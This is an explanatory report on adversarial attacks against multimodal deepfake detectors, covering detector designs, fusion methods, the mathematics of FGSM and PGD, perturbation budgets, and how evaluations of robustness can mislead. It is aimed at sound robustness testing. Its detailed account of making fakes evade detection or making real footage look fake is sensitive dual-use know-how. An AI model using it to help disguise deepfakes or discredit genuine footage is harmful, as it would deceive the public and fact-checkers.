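# Projected gradient descent attacks on multimodal deepfake detectors, and whether gradient masking makes a detector robust

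## What is a multimodal deepfake detector, and what counts as an attack on it?

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that a generative model has produced or altered so that it passes for genuine. A deepfake detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that classifies such files as real or fake. It is multimodal if it combines two or more kinds of input or feature to make that decision, such as the picture and sound of a video, or the pixels and frequency spectrum of a photograph.

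The weak point of every detector is that whoever uploads a file controls its contents. Changes too faint for a viewer to notice can reverse the detector's classification. The standard way to find such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the detector's gradients to guide the search. Some detectors withstand PGD because no change within the permitted range reverses the classification, but others withstand it only because their gradients are missing or misleading, which is called gradient masking.

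### Three designs

Many deepfake detectors for talking-head video compare lip movement with speech. A speaker's lips close on a "p" or a "b", but a forged mouth may close slightly late or not at all. *Leave No Stone Unturned* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such detector, HAVIC. It cuts a video into 3.2-second windows, takes 16 cropped face frames from each, and converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time. Separate encoders (networks that turn raw input into lists of numbers, called features) process the frames and the spectrogram. Another module exchanges information between the two streams, and a small classifier then classifies the result. HAVIC classified 99.8% of the test videos correctly on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of older deepfakes. On clips from current commercial generators, its AUC, the chance that a random fake scores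 higher than a random real clip, was only about 76%, where guessing gives 50%.

Lip-speech agreement also weakens when people sing. In *From Talking to Singing*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an existing detector on videos of talking and singing. The scores of real and fake clips overlapped by 26.4% for talking and 77.6% for singing. Their own detector therefore adds a cue from the whole face and computes how much weight to give the face, mouth and sound in each file.

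A second design needs only one image, from which it computes several views. *CAMME* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracts one set of features from the pixels, another from a caption, and a third from the image's discrete cosine transform. The transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine texture, and generators often leave traces in the finer patterns. CAMME uses the caption because real photographs tend to have more varied content than images made from a short prompt. If an image comes without a prompt, the captioning model BLIP writes the text. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (Kirui, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines only the pixels and a Fourier spectrum.

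The third design compares appearance with motion, which video generators have trouble keeping consistent. For example, a hand may suddenly appear on someone's shoulder. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGC video detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features*, use one branch to extract texture and frequency features from each frame and another to compute optical flow, an estimate of how points move between consecutive frames. Their detector reached 94.3% accuracy on a dataset they assembled.

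### Separate inputs and derived views

All three designs are called "multimodal", but they put an attacker in different positions. A video's picture and sound are separate data, so anyone can alter one without changing the other, and forgers already do. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (2024) therefore sorts videos into four classes: both tracks real, both fake, only the picture fake, and only the sound fake. In *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation*, Nie, Ni and colleagues (2025) likewise model three kinds of trace, found in the sound, in the picture and in the relation between them.

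Derived views are not independent in this way, because the detector recomputes the spectrum, caption and optical flow from whatever pixels it receives. An attacker who changes the pixels therefore changes the input to every branch at once. Each coefficient of a cosine transform is a weighted sum over the whole image, so altering a single pixel shifts nearly all of them. A caption changes more abruptly, because a small change to the pixels either leaves the words the same or replaces some of them. Motion is no safer from small pixel changes. In *CivicBench*, a study of generated political video, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) examined the motion vectors that a video codec stores for each block of pixels. They could guarantee that a vector would survive a change of one brightness step per pixel for only 5% to 11% of blocks.

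The distinction depends on where the data comes from, so a single detector can involve both cases. A caption that BLIP generates from the pixels is a derived view, while a prompt that arrives with the image is a separate input, which an uploader could rewrite without changing the pixels. HAVIC's spectrogram is a derived view of the sound wave, but the sound wave is independent of the picture.

### From several branches to one verdict

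Fusion is the step where a detector combines its branches into one score. In early fusion, the detector joins the inputs, or features taken from them, into one long vector and passes it to a single classifier. Papers use "early" differently. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer data, uses it only for raw or barely processed inputs, while *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses it for image and text features that separate encoders have already extracted.

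In late fusion, each branch produces its own output, and the detector then merges the outputs by averaging, voting or using another small classifier. Rybarczyk, Roszkowski and Komorowski (2026), in *DFD-Lab*, implement about the simplest version. Their picture and sound branches each give a "real" score and a "fake" score at every moment of the clip, and the detector keeps the largest "real" score and the largest "fake" score.

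Cross-attention merges the branches earlier, at the level of features. The detector compares the features of one branch with those of another, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the second branch's features. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q holds the first branch's features, K and V hold two learned versions of the second branch's features, and d is the length of a feature vector. The weights depend on the file, so the caption can influence the result more for some images than for others. Khan and colleagues tested several fusion methods on images from generators that were absent from training. Cross-attention reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed fakes and false alarms) of 81.6%, against 73.6% for a weighted average that used the same weights for every image.

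Whichever fusion method the detector uses, its last layer outputs a raw number, called a logit, or one logit per class. The detector converts the logits into a score, often with the softmax function. If the logits are 3 for "fake" and 1 for "real", the score for "fake" is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. The detector flags the file as fake when this score reaches a threshold, τ.

Cakiroglu and colleagues set the threshold τ for each detector so that it would flag 5% of real clips, because a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms. Published detectors that kept their thresholds from training flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real clips in political footage.

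The loss measures how wrong the detector is on a file with a known label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. For a fake with a score of 0.88, it is about 0.13. If the "fake" logit drops from 3 to 0, the score falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, which shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each number increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels or audio samples, and changes those to raise the loss.

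### The attack and its budget

Let x be a file and δ (delta) a change to it, with one entry for every pixel value or audio sample. The change is a successful attack if it meets two conditions:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that the largest entry of δ, ignoring its sign, is at most the budget ε (epsilon);
- the detector judged x correctly and gives the opposite verdict on x + δ.

The altered file must also remain valid, with no pixel below 0 or above 255. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of audio-visual models in general, uses nearly the same definition for sound. It distinguishes attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer from attacks meant to produce any wrong answer. The two kinds are the same for a detector, which has only two possible answers. A video with sound needs separate budgets for pixels and audio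 samples because they have different units.

The budget limits the change to each value, not the total change. CAMME takes colour images of 320 by 320 pixels, which hold 307,200 values, and the attacker may change every one by up to ε.

Papers state ε on two scales, which makes their results easy to misread. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a gray level. Many programs divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 255 converts back, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is 8 gray levels, and 0.1 is 25.5. Khan and colleagues attacked CAMME with ε = 0.1, more than six times the largest budget in Cakiroglu and colleagues' tests, which used 1, 2 and 4 gray levels. Cakiroglu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the verdict was still wrong after they had saved the clip with whole-number pixel values. Surviving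 a larger budget would be more impressive, provided the attack used that budget well.

Compression, blur and random noise can also cause a detector to make errors, but they don't count as attacks here because nobody chose them with the detector in mind. Papers often report tests of such damage under the heading of robustness, yet a detector can withstand a great deal of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has computed for it. Wen and colleagues also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. The attacks in this report change only the file, not the detector.

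### Two goals and two levels of knowledge

An attacker can alter a fake so that the detector passes it as real (evasion), or alter a real file so that the detector flags it as fake (framing). Framing is useful to anyone who wants to disown genuine footage. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested both attacks on political video. With a budget of one gray level, they made four of the six published detectors they attacked flag nearly every real clip as fake. Many evaluations omit framing. For example, Khan and colleagues attacked 1,700 images, all fake, so their figures cover only evasion.

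Evasion and framing may require opposite changes when a detector compares picture and sound. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes an attack that creates mismatches between the two streams, though it targets general audio-visual models, not deepfake detectors. Against a detector that treats a mismatch as a sign of forgery, the same method would presumably make framing easier and evasion harder.

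Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the detector's full design and weights, and so can compute the gradients that PGD requires. A black-box attacker has neither, but can compute the change on another model, hoping it carries over (a transfer attack), or submit altered versions of the file and watch the output (a query attack). Cakiroglu and colleagues used a query attack called Square, which needs only the detector's scores, with 1,000 queries per clip. White-box access is a reasonable assumption because many detectors are public, and a detector that is safe only while its weights are secret stops being safe if they leak.

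### Robust accuracy

The attack success rate, for one attack on one detector, is the share of attacked files whose verdict the attack reverses. Robust accuracy describes the detector alone. It is the share of files that the detector classifies correctly under every change δ within the budget, including changes that no attack has found.

Cakiroglu and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the score. A fake stays flagged under every permitted change exactly when its score exceeds the threshold by at least the largest drop that any such change can cause. Nobody can find that largest drop by trying every change. With a budget of one gray level, almost every value in a 320 by 320 image can go down, stay the same or go up, and the number of possible images has more than 146,000 digits. PGD returns only one of these images, so the drop it achieves is a lower bound on the largest drop,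 and the accuracy left after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Suppose a detector classifies 950 of 1,000 files correctly and an attack reverses 300 of those verdicts. Robust accuracy is then at most 65%, since a better attack may reverse more. The figure also depends on which files are counted. Tau-Anchor, a detector that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained to resist attacks, still flagged 85.8% of attacked fakes at 2 gray levels. But they attacked only the fakes it had already flagged, which were 77.9% of all fakes, so 66.8% of all fakes were still flagged after the attack.

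A successful attack proves that a change within the budget can make the detector misclassify a particular file, and anyone can check the result. If the attack fails, such a change may still exist, because the search may have missed it.

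## Why do many small steps find a stronger perturbation than one large step?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value or audio sample by the full budget. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With the same budget, PGD usually raises the loss further, because the gradient changes along the way and FGSM uses only its initial value.

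### FGSM: one step of full size

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by treating the loss as if it rose in a straight line. Let L(x) be the loss on a file x with its true label, and let g be the gradient, with one entry for each of the file's n values. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole change is therefore

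δ = ε · sign(g).

Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

That sum explains how a change too faint to see can reverse a verdict. The detector CAMME takes images with 307,200 values. Suppose the average gradient entry has a size of only 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale. Shifting every value by one gray level in the direction that raises the loss then has a predicted gain of 307,200 × 0.001/255, or about 1.2. In the earlier example, a gain of roughly that size moved a fake's score from 0.88 to 0.27. Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because about half of its entries push the loss down. If the gradient entries are all about equally large, the typical net effect of random signs grows with the square root of n, so it is about 550 times smaller here.

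The approximation is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression, which converts a sum of the inputs with fixed weights into a score. The signs of the gradient are therefore the same everywhere, and no change within the budget does more damage than a single FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

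They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they too are nearly linear. With that budget, FGSM fooled a neural network on 89.4% of handwritten digits. But many networks are linear only within small regions of possible inputs, and the slope changes at each region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these borders are significantly denser along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. That may go too far, since an input can cross many borders without the slope changing much. But the finding does suggest that the first gradient goes out of date fastest in the direction where FGSM relies on it.

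### When the loss curves

For a smooth loss, the largest part of the error in the straight-line approximation is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. The predicted gain grows in proportion to the step size, but this error grows with the square of the step size. If an attacker splits the budget into ten equal steps and recomputes the gradient each time, every step has a tenth of the gain and about a hundredth of the error. Over all ten steps, the total gain is about the same as for one large step, but the total error is about a tenth as large.

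FGSM can get worse when its budget grows, which is one sign of the problem. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked an image classifier on 50,000 photographs. FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget of 2 gray levels, and raising the budget to 32 hardly lowered accuracy any further. A version with many small steps produced better attacks at budgets below 48 gray levels.

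Speech deepfake detectors show the same weakness more sharply. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022) measures the damage by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and anything higher means that the detector tends to rank attacked fakes as more genuine than real speech. Doubling the FGSM budget from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the EER from 81% to 71% on the detector LCNN and from 97% to 87% on SpecRNet. On a third detector, RawNet3, it stayed at 21%.

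A larger budget made PGD more damaging on all three, raising the EER on RawNet3 from 31% to 55%. The PGD variant limited the overall size of the change, while FGSM limited its largest entry, so these figures don't establish which attack is stronger. They do show that FGSM failed to find stronger perturbations that its budget allowed.

### PGD line by line

PGD repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale and corrects its course each time:

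1. **Random start.** Add to every value of the file a random number between −ε and ε.
2. **Gradient.** Run the detector on the altered file and compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. **Signed step.** Move every value by the step size α (alpha) in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. **Projection.** If a value is now more than ε from its original, return it to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values outside the valid range.
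5. **Repetition.** Go back to the gradient computation, for a fixed number of steps.
6. **Best point kept.** Return the altered file with the highest loss, because the last one is not always the best.

The middle of the procedure fits into one formula, where Π (capital pi) is the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

When ε limits the change to each value, projection moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed one. If a pixel started at 100 and ε is 4 gray levels, a step to 105 comes back to 104. The attack raises the loss, but the method is called "descent" because optimisation usually means minimising something, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

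A restart runs the whole procedure again from a new random point. The attacker keeps the best result from all the runs, or stops as soon as one reverses the detector's verdict.

Kurakin and colleagues had already described most of PGD as the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call I-FGSM. BIM takes the same signed steps and clips the values in the same way, but it starts from the original file instead of a random point. Repeating BIM therefore gives the same result unless something else in the attack or the detector is random, while each run of PGD can explore a different part of the permitted range.

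Papers don't use the names PGD and I-FGSM consistently. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) calls an attack PGD when it steps along the raw gradient and I-FGSM when it uses only the gradient's signs, and both attacks start from the unaltered recording. Readers need to check the algorithm and its settings to know what an evaluation tested.

### A worked example with picture and sound

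The difference is easy to see in a made-up detector with two numbers as its input. Let v be the change to a fake clip's video and a the change to its audio, each measured as a fraction of its own budget, so that both lie between −1 and 1. The detector flags the clip as fake when this score is positive:

s = 0.6 − v − 0.1a + 1.5va.

The unaltered clip scores 0.6, and the attacker wants to bring the score down. (Lowering the score of a fake raises the loss, so the attacker steps against the slope of s.)

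The product term, 1.5va, represents fusion. It makes the effect of changing the picture on the score depend on what the attacker has done to the sound. Cross-attention can produce such terms because it multiplies features from one branch by features from the other.

The score's slope is −1 + 1.5a in v and −0.1 + 1.5v in a. At the unaltered clip these slopes are −1 and −0.1, so increasing either number seems to lower the score, and FGSM sets both v and a to 1. The straight-line prediction for that point is 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, which would be a clear success. But the product term adds 1.5, so the actual score is 1.0 and the clip looks more fake than before.

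A shorter step in the same direction would also have failed. If v and a both equal t, the score is 0.6 − 1.1t + 1.5t², which never falls below about 0.40. Changing only the video would have worked, with a score of −0.4 at v = 1. But FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, so it used the entire audio budget for a predicted drop of 0.1 in the score and undid the benefit of changing the video.

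PGD with a step size of 0.25 does much better. To keep the arithmetic simple, this run starts at the unaltered clip and not at a random point:

| Step | v | a | Score | Slope as v increases | Slope as a increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.63 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −1.38 | 1.03 |
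| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.10 | −1.75 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.45 | −2.13 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.50 | 1.40 |

PGD's first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. After that step, the slope for the audio has changed sign, so PGD starts lowering a. After the third step, the detector classifies the clip as real. The fifth step would take v to 1.25, but the projection brings it back to 1. The sixth step reaches the lowest score possible within the budget.

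The starting point can determine which corner PGD reaches. From v = −0.5 and a = 0.75, PGD lowers v and raises a, reaches (−1, 1) after two steps and stays there. The score at that corner is exactly 0, so the clip only just passes. If the unaltered clip had scored 0.7 instead of 0.6, the run would have failed. With very small steps, about a quarter of evenly spread starting points lead to this corner and the rest to the better one. The chance that five independent random starts all end in the worse corner is less than one in a thousand.

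### Step size, number of steps and cost

If the steps are too large, the gradient can change substantially within a single step, which is the same problem FGSM has. Steps that are too small may never reach the edge of the allowed range, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least ε. With a random start it should be more, since a value that begins at one edge has to move 2ε to reach the other.

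Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one gray level at a time and allowed slightly more steps than the distance required, for example 10 steps for a budget of 8. *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025) instead describes ten steps of ε/10, which can never exceed the budget in total, so the attack needs no clipping to stay within it. But a value whose gradient changes sign even once ends up short of its limit. In the worked example, this rule would stop PGD after four steps, at −1.10, although it could have reached −1.80. Ten steps of ε/10 still raised the EER of one speech detector, a ResNet, above 99%, and that of another, SENet, above 70%.

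Each step requires one run of the detector and one backward pass to compute the gradient. FGSM does this once per file, while PGD does it once for every step of every restart. The extra computation is most noticeable when developers run PGD during training. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) estimates that, for a speech deepfake detector, one PGD step lengthened training by about 25%, five steps by about 115% and ten steps by about 220%.

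An evaluator only has to attack each test file once and can afford far more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained on attacked images. All of the attacks below had the same budget, 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy left |
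|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The classifier gets 4.4% of the images wrong under FGSM and 10.7% under the most thorough search, with the same perturbation budget. The extra steps and the restarts each contributed to the increase, so an evaluation that reports "PGD" without its settings is hard to interpret.

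### FGSM and PGD on deepfake detectors

Uddin, Farooq and Malik compared the two attacks on twelve speech deepfake detectors and five datasets for *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). Six of the detectors take the raw sound wave and six take a spectrogram. The table shows their average AUC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Detectors | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sound wave | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
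| Spectrogram | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

PGD looks far stronger than FGSM against the raw-audio detectors, but the two attacks were tested with different budgets. Uddin and colleagues ran FGSM with five budgets from 0.001 to 0.2, and PGD with five from 0.003 to 0.06. FGSM therefore had both the smallest budget and the largest, which was more than three times PGD's maximum. A larger budget does not always help FGSM, and Kawa and colleagues' results show that it can make the attack worse. The paper by Uddin and colleagues also lists a PGD "step size" of 20, but this is probably the number of steps, because a step that large would carry every sample far beyond its limit.

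The spectrogram results deserve even less weight. On one of the five datasets, each of the six detectors has exactly the same AUC under FGSM, PGD and two other gradient-based attacks. Four different attacks are unlikely to produce identical figures for every detector, so the near-tie between FGSM and PGD may be poor evidence about either attack.

An older experiment offers a fairer test. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, attacked three detectors that protect voice-based identity checks from synthetic speech. They gave FGSM and PGD the same budgets, which applied to the values of a logarithmic spectrogram, and then turned the altered spectrogram back into sound. PGD had five random restarts, and its step size was the budget divided by the number of steps. These are the resulting EERs:

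| Detector | No attack | FGSM, budget 1 | PGD, budget 1 | FGSM, budget 5 | PGD, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

PGD with a budget of 1 did more damage to all three detectors than FGSM with a budget of 5. FGSM reduced the detectors to chance performance, while PGD made them rank most fakes above real speech. Even with the larger budget, the changes were hard to hear. Five listeners compared altered and original recordings from the attack on LCNN-big and matched them to a reference correctly 48.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

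The gap shrinks when the budget is very small. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM raised the EER of LCNN-big to 4.7% and PGD raised it to 6.3%. This fits the theory, because a loss that curves over a long distance can be nearly straight over a short one. Mądry and colleagues also found that for small budgets, FGSM often finds a point close to the one PGD finds.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors of manipulated face images with FGSM and PGD, giving both attacks a budget of 9 gray levels. With full knowledge of the detector, FGSM succeeded on 71.7% of the images and PGD on 99.6%, averaged over the five detectors. PGD needed only four steps of 4 gray levels from a random start, so a short search can be enough against detectors without any defence.

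### When does the search level off?

An attack's success rate usually rises quickly over the first steps and then flattens. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed this in 2024 on four speech detectors, using 100 synthetic recordings from each of three datasets. Their attacks reached their highest success rate after about 50 steps. On the two datasets whose speech generators were new to the detectors, that rate was almost always close to 100%. On the third, whose training portion had been used to train the detectors, it ranged from 60% to 100% depending on the step size. A success rate that flattened at 60% would have looked like partial robustness, even though a different step size could fool the same detector more often.

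Fifty steps can't be relied on for every detector either. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), Kayhan and Yan fixed the PGD budget at 0.005 and adjusted the number of steps for each detector to aim for similar success rates. With 20 steps, PGD fooled AASIST on 94.0% of the fakes and Res-TSSDNet on 82.5%. Even with 100 steps, it fooled RawGAT-ST on only 73.2%. If an evaluator gave all three detectors 20 steps, part of the apparent difference in robustness would come from stopping too early on RawGAT-ST.

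In speaker verification, a related task, an attack was still getting stronger after 100 steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) covers systems that check who is speaking, not whether the speech is synthetic. Its attack is a variant of I-FGSM with momentum, which blends earlier gradients into each new step. Against one system, the EER rose from 1.3% without an attack to 12.9% after 5 steps, 46.4% after 20 and 69.4% after 50. It reached 77.8% after 100 steps and 81.2% after 200, so an evaluation that stopped at 20 would have missed much of the increase.

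### The case for PGD as the standard attack

Even if the loss curve has truly flattened, PGD may have reached only a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss but a higher point exists elsewhere. A neural network's loss has many local maxima, which could make PGD an unreliable test. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is reliable because the local maxima it finds tend to be about equally high.

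Their evidence came from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, so the runs had not all found the same point.

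From this they conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand the others. The networks they trained on PGD examples did resist a range of other attacks. This is why researchers usually test a defence with PGD first, and also use PGD to generate training examples.

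The conjecture is unproven, however, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist. Random starts would rarely find a maximum that can be reached from only a tiny share of the permitted range. The experiments also covered only image classifiers with a single input, so they don't show that the losses of a detector with several fused inputs cluster in the same way. They don't cluster in the two-number example, which was built to make fusion matter. One corner gives a score of 0 and the other gives −1.8.

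Runs that end with similar losses can also produce different classifications, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer for an image near the decision threshold. Twenty restarts lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, even though the final losses for each image were close together.

The most serious gap is that PGD can increase the loss only if the gradient points towards higher loss. If a detector rounds its input so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere, all 100,000 runs stay where they began. Their losses may also cluster tightly, but that would not show whether a harmful change exists.

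## How is PGD run on several inputs, and do more modalities make a detector harder to fool?

When a detector takes both picture and sound, an attacker can run PGD on both at once, using a single loss and a separate perturbation budget for each. A second input makes evasion harder if the attacker cannot alter it, or if the detector flags a file whenever either branch does, but it also gives the attacker something else to change. In tests on general audio-visual models without defences, researchers brought accuracy close to zero, in some cases by changing only one input.

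### One loss, two changes

Let v stand for the pixels of a video and a for its audio samples, with budgets εᵥ and εₐ. Joint PGD follows the same steps as PGD on one input, adapted for two:

1. Start each input at a random point within its own budget.
2. Compute one loss from the detector's final score, and run one backward pass to get its gradient for both inputs.
3. Move the pixels by their own step size, αᵥ, and the audio samples by theirs, αₐ.
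4. Project each input back into its own budget and valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step, and finally return the picture and sound that together gave the highest loss.

In symbols, with a separate projection Π for each input:

vₜ₊₁ = Πᵥ(vₜ + αᵥ · sign(∇ᵥL(vₜ, aₜ)))

aₜ₊₁ = Πₐ(aₜ + αₐ · sign(∇ₐL(vₜ, aₜ)))

Both lines use the loss at the same point, so each change to the sound depends on the changes already made to the picture. This is why PGD reversed the direction of the audio change after its first step in the earlier two-number example. An attacker who computed the best change to each input separately and then combined them would have ended at the same bad point as FGSM.

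PGD needs gradients with respect to the raw inputs, and getting them can take some engineering. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked TalkNet, a model that detects whether a visible person is the one speaking. They first had to rewrite its feature extraction so they could compute gradients back to the sound wave.

A view derived from another input, such as optical flow computed from video frames, has no perturbation budget of its own. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the contributions from each branch. Hong and colleagues' video detector computes optical flow with dense inverse search, a conventional OpenCV algorithm that ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through. Plain PGD would therefore get no gradient from the motion branch, even though every altered frame also alters the flow.

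### Setting the two budgets

A budget of 0.06 for pixels can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.06 for audio samples, because the two inputs use different scales and people notice different things in them. A small hiss is inaudible under loud speech but obvious in a pause, and a faint change to a pixel is easier to see on a plain wall than on grass.

The budgets also determine which input carries the attack. Under the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, the predicted rise in the loss from a joint attack is

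εᵥ · (sum of |gᵥ|) + εₐ · (sum of |gₐ|),

where gᵥ and gₐ are the gradients for the pixels and the audio samples. Doubling the audio budget doubles the second term. A finding that "the sound is harder to attack" may therefore only mean that the researchers gave the sound a small budget.

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) used a budget of 0.06 for both inputs, which is about 15 gray levels for pixels between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues instead kept the pixel budget at 1,000 times the audio budget, with 0.5 for pixels and 0.0005 for audio in their main tests. A pixel budget of 0.5 would badly distort the picture on a 0 to 1 scale, so it presumably refers to the 0 to 255 scale, where it is half a gray level. If so, saving the video in an ordinary format would undo most of the change to the picture, because pixel values would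 be rounded to whole gray levels.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could notice perturbations within their budgets. Five volunteers watched and listened to an original clip, an attacked version and a copy of one of the two, and had to say which one the copy matched. They were right 53.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the test used only 12 pairs of clips.

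Another method is to measure quality while varying the attack. In a 2024 study of speech detectors, Liu and colleagues changed the budget, step size and number of steps, and tracked both the success rate and ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of sound quality. They then asked listeners whether the attacked speech still sounded like the original speaker. This relates the budget to what a listener would notice, and a similar test for pixels would make the audio and pixel budgets easier to compare.

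### Why the joint attack is at least as strong

Let W(εᵥ, εₐ) be the highest loss that any permitted pair of changes can cause on a given file. A joint attacker may leave the sound exactly as it is, since a change of zero is within every budget. Every picture-only attack is therefore also a permitted joint attack, and so is every sound-only attack. It follows that

W(εᵥ, εₐ) ≥ W(εᵥ, 0) and W(εᵥ, εₐ) ≥ W(0, εₐ).

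A detector that classifies a file correctly under every joint change to its inputs also does so under every change to one input alone. Its robust accuracy under joint attack can therefore be no higher than the lower of the two single-input figures.

This is a statement about the worst case, which PGD may not find. Suppose an evaluator measures 40% accuracy after attacking the picture and 45% after attacking picture and sound together. The joint search missed changes that the picture-only search found. Robust accuracy under joint attack is at most 40%, so the 45% figure isn't evidence that attacking the sound helps the detector. FGSM also missed the worst case in the two-number example.

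The evaluator can fix this with little extra work by starting one joint run from the best picture-only result and another from the best sound-only result, then counting a file as fooling the detector if any of the attacks on it succeeds.

The inequality compares different attacks on one detector, so it doesn't show whether adding sound makes a detector harder to fool. Answering that requires comparing two models, one picture-only and one audio-visual, and the fusion method affects the result.

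### Two independent branches

Suppose a late-fusion detector has a picture branch and a sound branch that share nothing, and an attacker alters both inputs of every fake. The picture branch still flags 30% of the attacked fakes, and the sound branch flags 20%. If the two fail independently, both miss 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the fakes. A detector that needs only one flag then catches 44%, more than either branch alone.

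The same rule helps an attacker who wants to frame a real clip. If the attacker can make the picture branch flag 30% of real clips and the sound branch 20%, at least one of them gives a false flag on 44%. Requiring both flags turns the result around:

| Rule | Attacked fakes still flagged | Real clips successfully framed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture branch alone | 30% | 30% |
| Sound branch alone | 20% | 20% |
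| Either flag is enough | 44% | 44% |
| Both flags needed | 6% | 6% |

The designer of such a detector can make evasion harder by making framing easier, or the reverse, but the extra branch doesn't reduce both. An evaluation that attacks only fakes wouldn't measure framing, so it would make the "either flag" rule look like a clear improvement.

Ordinary false alarms also add up. If each branch flags 5% of unaltered real clips, the combined detector flags 9.75%. To get back to 5%, the designer has to raise both thresholds until each branch flags about 2.5%, and the detector then misses some fakes it would otherwise have caught.

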